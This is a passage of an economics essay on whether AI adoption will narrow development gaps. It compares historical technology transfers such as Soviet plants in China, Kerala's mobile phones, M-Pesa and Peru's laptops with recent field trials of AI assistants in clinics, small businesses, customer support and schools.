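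Microsoft attributes much of the surge to models that handle Asian languages better. On a broad test of knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 50% of questions correctly in Japanese and 70% in English. A later model, GPT-4o, scored 80% in Japanese and 89% in English. In South Korea, use rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean.

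If Microsoft is right, the supplier did part of the adaptation for these countries. The models got better at Japanese, for example, without any Japanese ministry having to retrain people. The timing fits this explanation, but Microsoft hasn't separated the effect of language from that of other changes, including falling prices and new national policies. Japan and South Korea also already had the connections, schools and companies that AI use depends on. Laos has far fewer of these, so it is stronger evidence for the optimists, but the number of people there who have tried AI may still be very small after a 31% rise.

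Traffic to AI websites gives another reason for optimism. *Who on earth is using generative AI?* (Liu and Wang, 2026), as summarised by WIPO, found that India, Brazil, Indonesia, the Philippines and Mexico used generative AI far more than their income, electricity consumption or use of search engines would predict. This comparison is closer to Comin and Mestieri's approach than Microsoft's count is, because it measures a country's AI use relative to what it can afford, and by that standard several middle-income countries are not behind.

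However, the predictions use the United States as their benchmark, and Americans use AI less than people in many other rich countries, so a country can exceed its prediction and still be well behind Singapore or Norway. Website traffic also misses people who reach AI through a phone app or inside other software, and it doesn't show whether a visit was for hospital work or a child's homework. Even on this measure, many low-income countries remain at an early stage.

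### How deep the use goes

The World Bank's business survey is better evidence of depth because the Bank asked firms what they do with AI. Small firms in six developing economies were nearly as likely as American ones to use chatbots, but they used them mostly for simple tasks. If the survey is representative, these firms have nearly caught up in first use but are still far from intensive use. However, the survey covers only six economies, and a single survey can't show whether the same firms will do more with AI next year.

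Programming is the clearest case of deep use. GitHub, a Microsoft service where programmers store and share code, recorded 83,000 code contributions associated with AI agents in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026. Total code uploads rose by 78% in a year worldwide and by 129% in Japan. People who hand whole tasks to agents have clearly gone beyond looking things up, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more useful software. Microsoft doesn't break these numbers down between richer and poorer countries, so we can't tell from them whether the weakest users are catching up.

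Microsoft also cites research by the consultancy McKinsey in which a significant share of organisations in Southeast Asia had moved beyond pilot projects, but gives no figure. In the same report, it says "intensity of use" is rising, citing 26 economies where more than 30% of working-age people now use AI, but that percentage measures how widely people have tried AI rather than how much they use it.

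So far the pattern favours the slow view, fairly strongly for older technologies, because most of the evidence that the gap in use has closed counts coverage as use. The case is weaker for AI. First use has spread quickly, the gap among people already online is modest, and better language skills seem to have drawn in many new users without any reform of surrounding institutions. But both views predicted quick progress at this stage. Overturning the slow view would require the small firms that now use chatbots for translation to be using AI to run their stock, accounts and orders within a few years, and to be closing the gap with American firms as they did so.

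None of these figures helps much in judging whether early AI does harm, because a benefits office that used AI all day to refuse valid claims would still count as an intensive user.

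## What made earlier technology transfers succeed or fail

National figures on technology use combine all the reasons a country might make little use of a technology, from missing roads to staff who dislike it. Individual transfers are easier to interpret because there is usually a record of what the supplier sent and what the recipient already had. In the best cases, we also know what happened to similar groups that received nothing.

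### Machines with and without training

A supplier can send equipment, teach people, or do both. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested teaching alone in Indian weaving firms that already had looms, workers and customers but were often badly organised, with poor records of cloth defects and yarn stocks. From 2008, they sent management consultants into a randomly chosen group of plants for several months to set up routines for quality, maintenance and stock. Productivity in those plants rose by 17% in the first year, relative to the comparison plants.

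When Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the plants in 2017, they found that the plants had dropped about half of the new practices, often because a manager had left or the directors had no time (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020). But the plants still used more of the practices than the comparison plants did, and still performed better. The practices had also spread to other plants owned by the same firm but hardly at all to other firms, which fits Cohen and Levinthal's view that much useful knowledge is tied to particular people and routines.

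The Indian trial involved no new machines, so it can't show whether machines help without teaching. In *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, Giorcelli and Li (2026) studied a case where some factories got both and others got only machines. In the 1950s the Soviet Union helped China build copies of whole Soviet factories. These were known as the 156 Projects and were worth about 46% of China's 1949 GDP. China had little modern industry, and by one estimate its techniques were a century behind those of developed countries.

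Each plant was supposed to get the best Soviet machinery, along with Soviet experts who would stay three years on average. The experts taught engineers mathematics, physics and chemistry, and taught supervisors planning and quality control. They also introduced habits such as having each shift inspect the machines before handing them to the next. The Soviet Union had learned some of this from abroad only twenty years earlier. Its planners took "scientific management" from the United States in the early 1930s, and *The Effect of Western Technology on Soviet Industrial Development* draws on records of more than 5,000 North American specialists who went to work in and around the timber industry of Soviet Karelia.

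The Soviet-backed projects in China ran late, and the aid stopped when the two governments fell out in 1960. By then, some plants had received machines and training, some only machines, and some nothing. Giorcelli and Li report that the three groups had looked alike beforehand, and they follow the steel plants among them for four decades.

Plants that received only machines did better than plants that received nothing for about six years. Their advantage then shrank, and after twenty years it was no longer statistically significant. Plants that also received training were about 20% ahead of the machines-only plants within twenty years, in both output and productivity, and about 50% ahead after forty. Only the trained plants developed new ways of making steel and replaced the Soviet equipment with modern machines when it became obsolete.

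The gap between trained and untrained plants grew by only about 1% a year, so a three-year evaluation could easily have missed it. In the sixth year, an evaluator comparing plants that got only machines with plants that got nothing would have concluded that the machines worked well without training. Most evaluations of AI last much less than six years.

A retraction gives serious reason for caution about these results. On 1 December 2026, the *American Economic Review* retracted an earlier paper by Michela Giorcelli that had reported much the same pattern in Italy. *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (2019) compared Italian firms that took part in an American aid programme in the 1950s with firms that lost their place through a budget cut. Firms that sent managers to the United States reportedly did better for at least fifteen years, while the gains of firms that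 received machines levelled off.

In a comment with the same title, Cantoni (2026) reported that the programme was much smaller than the article claimed and that he could not find the participating firms' records in the archives. According to the Daily Bruin's *Economics journal retracts UCLA professor’s article, citing evidence authenticity issues* (2026), a font specialist hired by the journal examined ten images of supposed 1950s documents and found that nine contained text from the digital era. Giorcelli contests the retraction.

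The Italian study therefore can't be used as evidence. The retraction doesn't cover the Chinese study, which has a second author and different data, but Il Post's *C'è un grosso caso di frode nel mondo accademico* (2026) reports that other economists have since questioned more of Giorcelli's work. The Italian study's matching result no longer supports the Chinese one, and the Chinese figures are best treated as provisional until someone independent has checked the plant records.

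*Industrial clusters in the long run* (Heblich, Seror and colleagues, 2026), an independent study of the same Soviet projects, compared counties that hosted the plants with similar counties that did not. The host counties were 80% more productive in 1982 but 20% less productive by 2010. Heblich and colleagues attribute the decline to a lack of innovation among other local businesses, which they blame on specialisation. The trained steel plants could still have done well while the counties around them declined, and Giorcelli and Li found that gains spread only to businesses that bought from or sold to those plants. However, anyone who judged the whole policy in 1982 would have been wrong about its long-run effect on the host counties.

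A Soviet rolling mill wears out, and its owner has to know enough to replace it, whereas a supplier can upgrade the model behind a chatbot without the user doing anything. AI's benefits may therefore be less likely to fade for lack of upgrading. But Chinese plants kept their Soviet machines when Soviet aid stopped. If a foreign supplier withdrew a hosted AI system from a district health office, the office would keep only its exported records and whatever its staff had learned. An open-weight model on the office's own computer would be more like the mill, since the office could keep it but would have to know enough to replace it.

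### Technical books in Japanese

After 1868 Japan's new Meiji government set out to acquire Western industry. It hired foreign engineers and sent students abroad, but most Japanese could not read the manuals. The country had a large reading public, a publishing trade and a state that could pay for translation. But the Japanese language still lacked words for many machines and processes, even though the previous government's translators had published an English–Japanese dictionary in 1862. Someone had to invent these words before anyone could translate a book on how to build an engine.

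In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (2024), Réka Juhász, Shogo Sakabe and David Weinstein measured the effect of access to written technical knowledge. They counted technical works in different languages, and compared the wording of patents with descriptions of industries to estimate how much each industry stood to gain from British inventions. Comparative advantage moved towards the industries with the most to gain only in countries and colonies with access to written technical knowledge. Japan saw this shift only after its government had made as much technical knowledge available as Germany had in 1870.

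Comparing industries within a country helps separate the effect of translation from that of the other Meiji reforms, because better ports or courts would have helped all exporters. The separation is incomplete because the government also built railways and technical schools, which probably helped engineering more than tea. A foreign engineer in a shipyard may also have passed on as much knowledge as many books.

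The Meiji translation effort is the most encouraging precedent for the view that AI can do much of the absorbing itself. If models handle Lao well, a ministry in Laos no longer needs decades of translation before its engineers can read a manual in their own language. But the Meiji translators also gave Japanese engineers a shared set of terms. If engineers each get their own translation from a chatbot, they may end up with several words for the same valve, and someone will still have to choose one for the drawings.

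### Skipping the landline and the bank branch

The fishermen of northern Kerala, in southern India, used to sell their sardines at their home beach. Markets lasted only a few hours in the morning, sardines spoil quickly, and nobody at sea could find out whether another beach had more buyers. Robert Jensen's *The Digital Provide* (2007) begins with a morning in January 1997 when eleven fishermen found no buyers at their beach and dumped their catch, while 27 buyers at beaches within 15 kilometres were about to go home without fish.

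Mobile phone companies then reached three stretches of this coast at different times between 1997 and 2000. Jensen surveyed 300 boats every week, so he could compare fishermen who had just got a signal with those still waiting for one. Fishermen with phones began to call ahead and sail to the beach with the best price. Before phones, they had wasted between 5% and 8% of the catch, and afterwards they wasted practically none. Their profits rose by about 8% on average, and the price consumers paid fell by about 4%.

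The fishermen went straight to mobile phones, skipping fixed telephones, which would have been useless in a boat. They already had the other things they needed, including engines, buyers at several beaches, and masts close enough to the shore to give a signal at sea. They also had to be free to sell where they liked, because a fisherman who has promised his catch to a moneylender gains nothing by learning that the price is higher down the coast. Imam and Temple think that AI's largest gains for development may similarly come from cheap tools applied to problems where information or expertise is the main thing missing.

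Kenya had few safe ways to send money. Few villages had a bank branch, so people who worked in the city sent cash home with a bus driver or a friend, or took it themselves. In 2007 the mobile operator Safaricom launched M-Pesa, which lets a customer hand cash to a local shopkeeper, send the value by text message, and have a relative collect cash from a shopkeeper near them.

In 2014, William Jack and Tavneet Suri found that when households suffered a shock such as illness or a lost job, those that didn't use M-Pesa, Kenya's mobile money service, cut their consumption by about 7%. Users did not have to cut theirs, partly because they received more money from friends and relatives. In *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (2016), Suri and Jack used the spread of M-Pesa agents between 2008 and 2010 to estimate the effect on households by 2014. They concluded that M-Pesa had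 lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of Kenyan households, out of poverty, and that many women had moved from farming into business.

The second result is less certain than the first, because shopkeepers may have signed up as agents in places that were about to prosper anyway. Suri and Jack tested for this and did not find it. Milford Bateman, Maren Duvendack and Nicholas Loubere objected in 2019 that the study also paid too little attention to debt and small business failures.

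M-Pesa's customers didn't need a bank branch, but the service still needed banks to hold their money in trust. It also needed a regulator willing to let a telephone company handle payments, and thousands of shopkeepers with cash on hand. Kenya already had the banks, and its central bank allowed the launch in 2007, so only the network of shopkeepers was missing. Safaricom, which ran M-Pesa, recruited and trained these agents and paid them commission, because it earned nothing from a village where nobody could collect cash. Few AI suppliers have a comparable reason to make sure that a clinic using their product can get blood tests.

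### Tractors, shoes and laptops

From the colonial period onwards, governments and donors brought tractors to farms in sub-Saharan Africa that had relied on the hoe. Many of the tractors stood idle. The usual explanation is a lack of credit, fuel and repairs, but Imam and Temple, drawing on Hans Binswanger and Graeme Donovan, also point out that the tractors were designed for places with different wages and different kinds of farm.

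Prabhu Pingali, Yves Bigot and Binswanger explained the mismatch in 1987. Where land is plentiful, a farmer burns a patch of bush, plants among the stumps with a hoe, and moves on after a few years when the soil is exhausted. Neither an ox plough nor a tractor can work among stumps. Digging them out is heavy work, worthwhile only if the farmer means to stay on the same field for many years, which people do when land becomes scarce or a good market is near. In many places, then, the tractor saved labour on ploughing, which farmers did not yet do, so mechanics and diesel alone would not have made it succeed.

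A tool that fails in one decade may succeed unchanged a generation later, so the earlier failure of tractors in Africa doesn't mean they will never suit farms there. Xinshen Diao and colleagues reported in 2014 that demand for hired tractors was growing in Ghana, as farmers cultivated their land more often and labour became more expensive.

The Morogoro shoe factory in Tanzania failed despite having modern machines and plenty of workers. The World Bank, which helped to pay for it in the 1970s, described the failure in *Assessing Aid* (1998). Planners expected the factory to export most of its shoes to Europe, but it never ran at more than 4% of its capacity, exported nothing and stopped production in 1990. The building had aluminium walls and no ventilation, which made it unsuitable for the climate. Without a comparison group, it is hard to say how much of the blame belongs to the building,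 the managers or Tanzania's economic crisis in those years.

One Laptop per Child, a non-profit founded in 2005, designed a cheap, sturdy computer for children in poor countries. Peru was its largest customer and bought more than 800,000 machines. Julian Cristia and colleagues compared rural primary schools that the government had chosen at random to receive laptops with schools that had not received them. After about fifteen months, the first group had 1.18 computers per pupil and the second had 0.12, but pupils in both groups did equally well in mathematics and language.

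The benefits may have needed more time, as they did in electrified factories. *Laptops in the Long Run*, by Santiago Cueto and colleagues, tested this with ten years of records from 531 schools. Children who had received laptops were no more likely to finish school or go to university. There was some evidence that pupils in the schools given laptops moved up through the grades more slowly. The children became better at using computers, but their teachers did not, and despite some training the teachers made little use of the laptops in lessons.

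Most schools never reorganised their teaching the way the factories had reorganised their floors, so their results did not improve after ten more years.

### A better tool that workers did not want

Technology transfer can go wrong even when the tool is free, simple and plainly useful, as it did among football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan. Workers there use a metal die to cut the 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons of a standard football from sheets of artificial leather. Pentagons do not fit together neatly, so cutting them wastes material. David Atkin and colleagues designed a die that packed the pentagons more tightly (*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, 2017). It increased the yield from about 250 pentagons per sheet to about 272, so each pentagon took 8% less material.

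The researchers gave the die to 35 firms chosen at random. The firms had everything they needed to use it, and nearly all would have saved money. Fifteen months later, only five had used it to any serious extent.

Atkin and colleagues suspected that the way firms paid discouraged workers from using the new die. Most cutters earned a fixed amount per piece, however much leather they wasted, and the die slowed them down at first. For example, a cutter who normally earned $5 a day would lose 50 cents a day if he or she worked 10% more slowly for the first few weeks, while the owner would keep all the savings on leather. Some cutters told their employers that the die didn't work well, and the owners, who did not cut leather themselves, had little basis for disagreeing.

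To test the explanation, the researchers went back to the firms that had received the die and randomly chose half of them. In each chosen firm, they offered one cutter and one printer about a month's earnings if they could show the owner that they knew how to use the die. Adoption rose significantly. The payment was small for the firm and did not change the die, so the obstacle must have been at least partly inside the organisation. This second test covered only about thirty firms, enough to show that incentives mattered but too few to measure precisely how much.

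The timing of an offer can matter as much as pay. Acemoglu and colleagues cite experiments in western Kenya by Esther Duflo and colleagues, in which farmers passed up fertiliser that looked profitable but bought it when offered free delivery for a short time just after the harvest.

Office workers usually earn a salary, so AI may create the opposite problem. A clerk who uses a chatbot to finish a day's letters by noon has good reason to keep using it and to hide this from the manager, who might assign more letters or cut jobs. The office would then use AI heavily without producing more. Like the cutter who says that a good tool is useless, the clerk leaves the manager without the information needed to reorganise the work.

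### Why famous cases mislead

These transfers are well known because they ended dramatically or because someone found a clever way to measure them, so they are not a representative sample. Many software projects that made a ministry slightly better or worse have never been written up, and a technology that succeeded in one place may have failed unnoticed in another.

Vodacom launched M-Pesa in South Africa in 2010, hoping for 10 million users, and closed it in 2016 with about 76,000 active ones. The service was much the same as in Kenya, but far more South Africans had bank accounts and so had less need for it. Price information by phone has also had mixed results. Marcel Fafchamps and Bart Minten ran a trial covering 100 villages in the Indian state of Maharashtra, giving farmers a free text-message service with crop prices and weather forecasts. They reported in 2012 that it had no significant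 effect on the prices farmers received. Most farmers can't change markets as easily as fishermen can take their catch to another beach.

*Multinational enterprises, technology diffusion, and host country productivity growth* (Xu, 2000) examines American multinationals in 40 countries from 1966 to 1994 rather than a few chosen cases. Technology transferred to the companies' foreign operations contributed to productivity growth in developed countries but not in less developed ones. Xu found that a country needed a minimum level of human capital to benefit, much as Benhabib and Spiegel did with different data. Some less developed countries may still have benefited, since the result is an average, but it suggests that Kerala and Kenya were unusually good outcomes for poorer countries.

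Choosing cases by their outcomes also makes explanations look better than they are. Once we know the phone worked, it is easy to say that it met a specific shortage. A planner in 1977 could also have said that a shoe factory would meet Tanzania's shortage of export earnings. The explanation is useful only if somebody can apply it beforehand, for instance by asking fishermen how often they fail to find a buyer and what they would do if they knew of one.

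### What separated the outcomes

| Transfer | Problem it addressed | What the recipient still lacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants in Indian weaving plants | Disorganised production | Managers who stayed, directors with time | Half the practices lapsed, but performance stayed higher |
| Soviet machines in China, without training | Outdated steelmaking | Engineers who could improve the plant | Gains faded within 20 years (provisional) |
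| Technical books in Japanese | Manuals that few could read | Engineers and schools, which the state also provided | Exports shifted towards modern industries |
| Phones in Kerala | Unknown prices at other beaches | Very little | Almost no waste, profits up 8% |
| M-Pesa in Kenya | No safe way to send money | Shopkeepers with cash, whom the company recruited | 2% of households lifted out of poverty |
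| Tractors in sub-Saharan Africa | Ploughing, which many farmers did not do | Cleared fields, credit, fuel and repairs | Many machines stood idle |
| Morogoro shoe factory | Low exports | A suitable building and a way to reach foreign buyers | At most 4% of capacity |
| Laptops in Peru | Few computers in schools | Teachers who used them in lessons | Better computer skills, no academic gain |
| Cutting die in Pakistan | Wasted leather | A reason for cutters to use it | Few adopters until workers received a payment |

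The clearest difference between the transfers that succeeded and those that failed is whether users already had the problem the tool solved. Kenyans were sending money home before M-Pesa, and fishermen in Kerala were throwing away sardines before they had mobile phones. Peruvian children lacked computers, but nobody had worked out which difficulty in learning to read or count a laptop would remove. Solving a real problem is still not enough if the tool benefits the owner but inconveniences the worker who uses it, as the cutting die did. Phones avoided this conflict in Kerala because the fishermen who made the calls also kept the extra money.

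Successful users could also tell quickly whether the tool had worked. People who sent cash to a relative soon knew whether it had arrived. Farmers needed a season to judge the new seeds of the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops from the 1960s, and Imam and Temple recount that they learned how to grow them partly from their neighbours' experience. Acemoglu and colleagues, citing Kaivan Munshi, add that this kind of learning is harder where neighbours differ more from one another. A nurse can't see how the next clinic uses its chatbot, or whether its patients got better, the way a farmer can see a neighbour's wheat.

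When a technology arrives without the complements it needs, someone has to be able and willing to provide them. The Meiji state provided them because it wanted industry, and Safaricom because it wanted customers. Donors who supplied tractors had less reason to arrange for repairs, because they could count the machines as delivered whether or not anyone could fix them.

AI resembles all of these transfers in some way, depending on how people use it. A mother who asks a chatbot to explain a prescription in her own language is in much the same position as the fisherman. She already has the phone, the problem is hers, and she needs nobody's permission. The main difference is that she may not find out whether the answer was right. When AI teaches or translates, it resembles the Japanese technical books. It resembles the Indian consultants less closely, because they walked around the plant and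 noticed faults that the owners had never asked about, while a chatbot mostly answers what it is asked.

A medical AI system that assumes a laboratory is available repeats the mistake made with tractors, because it was designed for different conditions. A school that gives every pupil a chatbot account without changing any lessons repeats what Peru did with laptops, although its pupils may use the chatbot far more than Peru's pupils used the laptops, including to avoid schoolwork.

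The health office's records system most resembles the cutting die. The ministry gets better figures and the medical officer gets earlier warnings, but the nurses get a slower form to fill in. Before buying the system, the office could ask what each nurse would gain from it in the first month. If the nurses would gain nothing, the office could abolish the paper register on the day the new system starts, or cut the form to the few questions that help the nurse treat the patient.

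## Whether AI helps weaker users most: the field experiments

Unlike a cutting die, AI can teach a reluctant worker how to use it, at whatever level the worker needs. It might therefore help weak users more than strong ones. Researchers have begun to test this by giving an AI tool to some people and not others, and checking who gains most.

Suppose a new caseworker settles five claims a day and an experienced colleague settles ten. If an AI assistant raises the newcomer to eight and the colleague to eleven, the newcomer goes from settling half as many claims as the colleague to almost three-quarters as many. Offices could then do good work with less training, which would make absorption easier. But if only the experienced colleague can tell good suggestions from bad, the newcomer might reach six and the colleague fifteen. The newcomer would then settle only 40% as many claims as the colleague,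 and AI would help most where people are already skilled.

An AI assistant could also narrow the gap between colleagues in a well-run office while widening the gap between that office and a badly run one. Evidence about colleagues therefore doesn't settle whether AI will narrow the gaps between organisations or countries.

### Support agents and shopkeepers

The best-known evidence that AI helps weaker workers most comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered questions about business software for a large company. The company gave them an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 that read each chat and suggested replies. Agents received it in stages, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

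With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The newest and least skilled agents improved by about 30%. The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

The assistant was trained on the company's own past conversations, including those handled by its best agents. It could pass their methods on to newcomers but had little to offer the best agents themselves. A company with no good agents, or no record of what they said, could not have built the same assistant. This company also measured every agent's results and had a steady supply of customers with similar problems. The study is strong evidence that AI can narrow differences between workers in a well-managed firm, but it doesn't show that a badly managed firm would catch up.

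The results were very different when people had to decide for themselves what to do with AI's advice. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 640 small-business owners in Kenya to receive either an adviser built on GPT-4, which they could consult through WhatsApp, or a standard business guide.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the published version, reports no detectable average effect on revenue and profit. But the adviser made owners whose businesses had been doing badly do nearly 10% worse, while those who had been doing well may have done over 15% better. If one shop earned $100 a month and another $200, changes of that size would leave them with about $90 and $230. Toyama's argument that technology multiplies existing ability would predict a widening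 gap, but here the weaker owners did worse with the adviser than without it.

Weak and strong owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which suggestions they acted on. For example, a shopkeeper advised to lower prices and find a cheaper supplier may lose money on every sale if they only lower prices. This explanation is tentative, because in the 2024 draft the researchers instead attributed the difference to weaker owners asking about harder problems. The difference between the two groups is more certain than the gain among the stronger owners.

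A support agent usually finds out within minutes whether a suggestion has solved the customer's problem, but a shopkeeper may wait months to learn whether a price cut was wise. Even then, a new competitor or a bad harvest could be the real reason sales changed.

### Better notes, but not clearly healthier patients

Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, see most of the patients. Penda first tried software with fixed rules, which couldn't handle the variety of cases, and then an early language-model assistant. It later developed AI Consult, which reads the record as the clinician types and warns them when something looks wrong.

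In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Robert Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 primary care visits, comparing those where clinicians had an AI decision-support tool with those where they didn't. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI Consult helped patients get better. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, which by then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients and followed them for two weeks.

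Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated failure rate was lower with AI, but the difference could have been due to chance, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Clinicians with AI wrote better notes and more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. The model cost about four cents per patient, less than the 15 cents the clinics saved on antibiotics.

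Few patients at these clinics got worse under either arrangement, which left little room for improvement. Penda already audited its clinicians' work and gave them regular feedback. A clinic without such checks might gain more from AI, but might also be less able to use it.

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied less highly trained staff at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Each of 21 community health workers examined patients and wrote care plans, which they could revise after receiving comments from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The experiment covered 660 patients, but the physicians' ratings come only from the roughly 450 they assessed after the researchers fixed an error in the order of the plans.

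After receiving the AI's feedback, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and in 95% of cases they said it had helped them provide better care. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and almost as many of the revised ones. The share of plans that left out at least one medicine the physician prescribed fell only from 66% to 64%. These small changes suggest that the AI did not make up for the workers' weaker training.

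The researchers had also told the model not to rely on excessive laboratory testing, a known fault of medical AI in Nigeria, and the results were mixed. Health workers had wanted to test more than half the patients for malaria, although under 3% had it during the dry season. The AI led them to drop 30 unnecessary malaria tests, but also one that would have been positive. In that case, the AI had told the worker to wait for a positive test before treating the patient, but the worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

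The AI also led workers to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infections, and each group of tests found only one case. When the researchers tested everyone with relevant symptoms for anaemia, 11% had it, so the AI may have been worse than a simple checklist at choosing whom to test. But with only 27 tests, the difference could be due to chance. The urine tests cost about 50 cents each, so they may have been worthwhile even though most were negative.

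### Good advice ignored and bad advice followed

Health workers in Kano appear to have barely filtered the model's advice, although a common defence of imperfect AI is that a person will catch its mistakes. The model suggested 3.8 changes per patient. Abaluck and colleagues found that 53% of these would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away. Their averages imply that health workers followed 37% of the helpful suggestions and 34% of the harmful ones. They were better at judging changes to prescriptions, following about half of the helpful ones and a third of the harmful ones.

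These figures assume the physician's plan was correct, which it won't always have been. Some of the trouble also came from health workers recording too little about their patients. But when the researchers gave the model the physician's description of the symptoms, its suggestions about tests improved only somewhat and its suggestions about medicines hardly changed.

The clinicians in Nairobi had nearly the opposite problem, because they often did not fully follow good advice. Agweyu and colleagues asked experts to review 1,000 of the AI's most serious warnings, and the experts rated 92% of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. The experts considered the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it justified only 28% of the time.

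Better AI would help with the problem in Kano, because workers who can't reject bad advice are safer when they get less of it. This matters because the models in all these trials are far weaker than the best systems of late 2026. Better AI would help less in Nairobi, where the advice was already mostly sound and clinicians often didn't use it. They might trust a better system more, but they might also need more time per patient, or a supervisor who asks why they ignored a serious warning.

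Both medical projects also show that the result depends heavily on who judges it. In Kano, university physicians read the notes for 59 of the patients and found errors in noticeably fewer of the revised plans, while the clinic physicians who had met the same patients saw no significant difference. The two groups disagreed mainly over high blood pressure, which the AI often prompted workers to treat. The university physicians may have understood the long-term risk better, or the clinic physicians may have known that a patient who had come about a fever was unlikely to take blood-pressure pills for years. Penda's results also looked better in the records than in patients' recovery. Evaluations based only on records therefore probably overstate how useful medical AI is.

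### Tutors that give hints

AI is better suited to schoolwork than to running a shop, because most exercises have a known answer and pupils can find out at once whether theirs is right. Rori, a mathematics tutor used in Ghana, sends short lessons and questions by text message to basic phones. Owen Henkel and colleagues (2024) compared about 1,000 pupils in 11 schools. Some of the schools added two half-hour sessions with Rori each week for eight months. The World Bank reports that pupils who used Rori gained nearly a full year of learning for about $5 each.

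Rori's pupils also got an extra hour of mathematics a week, and nobody knows how much they would have learned from an hour with a textbook, so it is unclear whether Rori was exceptionally good value for money. With only eleven schools, one very good headteacher could also affect the result.

The size of a gain in "years of learning" also depends on how test scores are converted into years. Researchers usually measure gains in standard deviations, which are based on how widely pupils' scores vary, and Rori's gain was 0.36 standard deviations. The World Bank elsewhere counts one standard deviation as at least 4.7 years of ordinary schooling in poorer countries, which would make Rori's gain 1.7 years instead of nearly one. Either figure sounds large partly because pupils in many of these schools learn so little in an ordinary year.

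In Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025) randomly offered secondary pupils a six-week after-school programme in which they practised English with Microsoft's Copilot, then based on GPT-4, with guidance from teachers. Their overall scores rose by 0.31 standard deviations on a test that included questions about AI and computers, which the programme had also taught. The gain in English alone was 0.23, and their scores in the ordinary end-of-year examination rose by 0.21. Pupils at every level benefited, but those who started with better marks gained more.

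The design of the tutor can matter as much as the pupil's ability. In Türkiye, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some secondary pupils an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot for mathematics practice and others a version designed to give hints instead of answers. Both groups did better while they had the AI. On a later exam without it, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than pupils who had never had AI, but the hints largely prevented this. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the difference must come from the design rather than from pupils' choice of tutor.

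Ghana and Nigeria are among the more successful cases. *Can EdTech Close Learning Gaps?* (Alegría Burneo and colleagues, 2026), a review written as a World Bank background paper, found an average gain of 0.12 standard deviations from thirty sessions of AI tutoring. The average covers only six studies in five countries, and the Bank warns that small pilots may overstate what a national programme would achieve.

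### Forecasts and court cases

All these tools advise or teach people, who then have to act well on what they learn. Governments can instead use AI in the back office, where a few specialists run one system for everybody. The World Bank prefers back-office uses for public services, mainly because they are easier to put in place. A ministry that gives 5,000 nurses a chatbot has to provide all of them with devices, internet connections, local-language support and training, and its bill rises with use. A weather office needs only a handful of trained people and can send forecasts to another thousand villages at little extra cost. Back-office systems also mostly use predictive AI, which has had longer to mature, and officials can often test its predictions against their own past records.

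Fiona Burlig and colleagues (2025) gave farmers in randomly chosen villages in Telangana, India, a forecast of when the monsoon would arrive. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they expected could plant less and put their money elsewhere, while those with better news could plant more. The World Bank puts the benefit at more than half that of a large irrigation scheme. The farmers didn't have to question the forecast or know how it was made, but they did have to be free to change their plans. The trial measures the value of a good forecast, so it's evidence for AI only to the extent that AI makes such forecasts better or cheaper.

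Kenya's courts used to find mediators by telephone and track them in spreadsheets, which could take ten days per case. An algorithm now suggests a mediator immediately, based on qualifications, availability and past results, and a court officer makes the final choice. The courts assign more than 10,000 cases a year to over 1,500 mediators this way, most within a day. The World Bank projects that the algorithm could eventually raise the share of cases that mediators resolve by up to 8%. The courts had already moved their records onto a digital platform, which gave the algorithm data to learn from.

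Supplying clinics poses a similar problem. In Sierra Leone, a machine-learning system that allocated medicines to clinics increased access to essential drugs by 19%.

Back-office AI can still fail badly. In Bangladesh, Emily Aiken and colleagues tested whether patterns of mobile phone use could identify the poorest fifth of households for cash payments. Their algorithm found 32% of those households, while a conventional survey of what people owned found 52% and random selection would have found 21%. Phone use was a weak guide to poverty there, and some poor people had no phone or often changed numbers. Aiken and other colleagues had more success in Togo during the pandemic, when the government had no register of the poor and needed to send money quickly. Selecting recipients by phone records missed 4% to 21% fewer poor people than selecting them by district.

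The researchers in Bangladesh had visited 5,000 households to measure what they consumed, so they knew that the algorithm had failed. A ministry that used the algorithm without such a survey would have received a complete, official-looking list of the wrong people. Back-office AI still requires someone to judge its output, though fewer people need to do so.

### What the people who gained had in common

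| Tool | Model | Task | When a mistake becomes apparent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-support assistant | GPT-3 | Solve a software problem | Within minutes | Newer and weaker agents gained most |
| Business adviser in Kenya | GPT-4 | Run a small business | After months, if at all | Weaker owners did worse |
| Penda's AI Consult | GPT-4o | Treat almost any patient | After days, if the patient returns | Better notes, no clear change in recovery |
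| English tutor in Nigeria | GPT-4 | Practise set topics | During the lesson | All gained, stronger pupils most |
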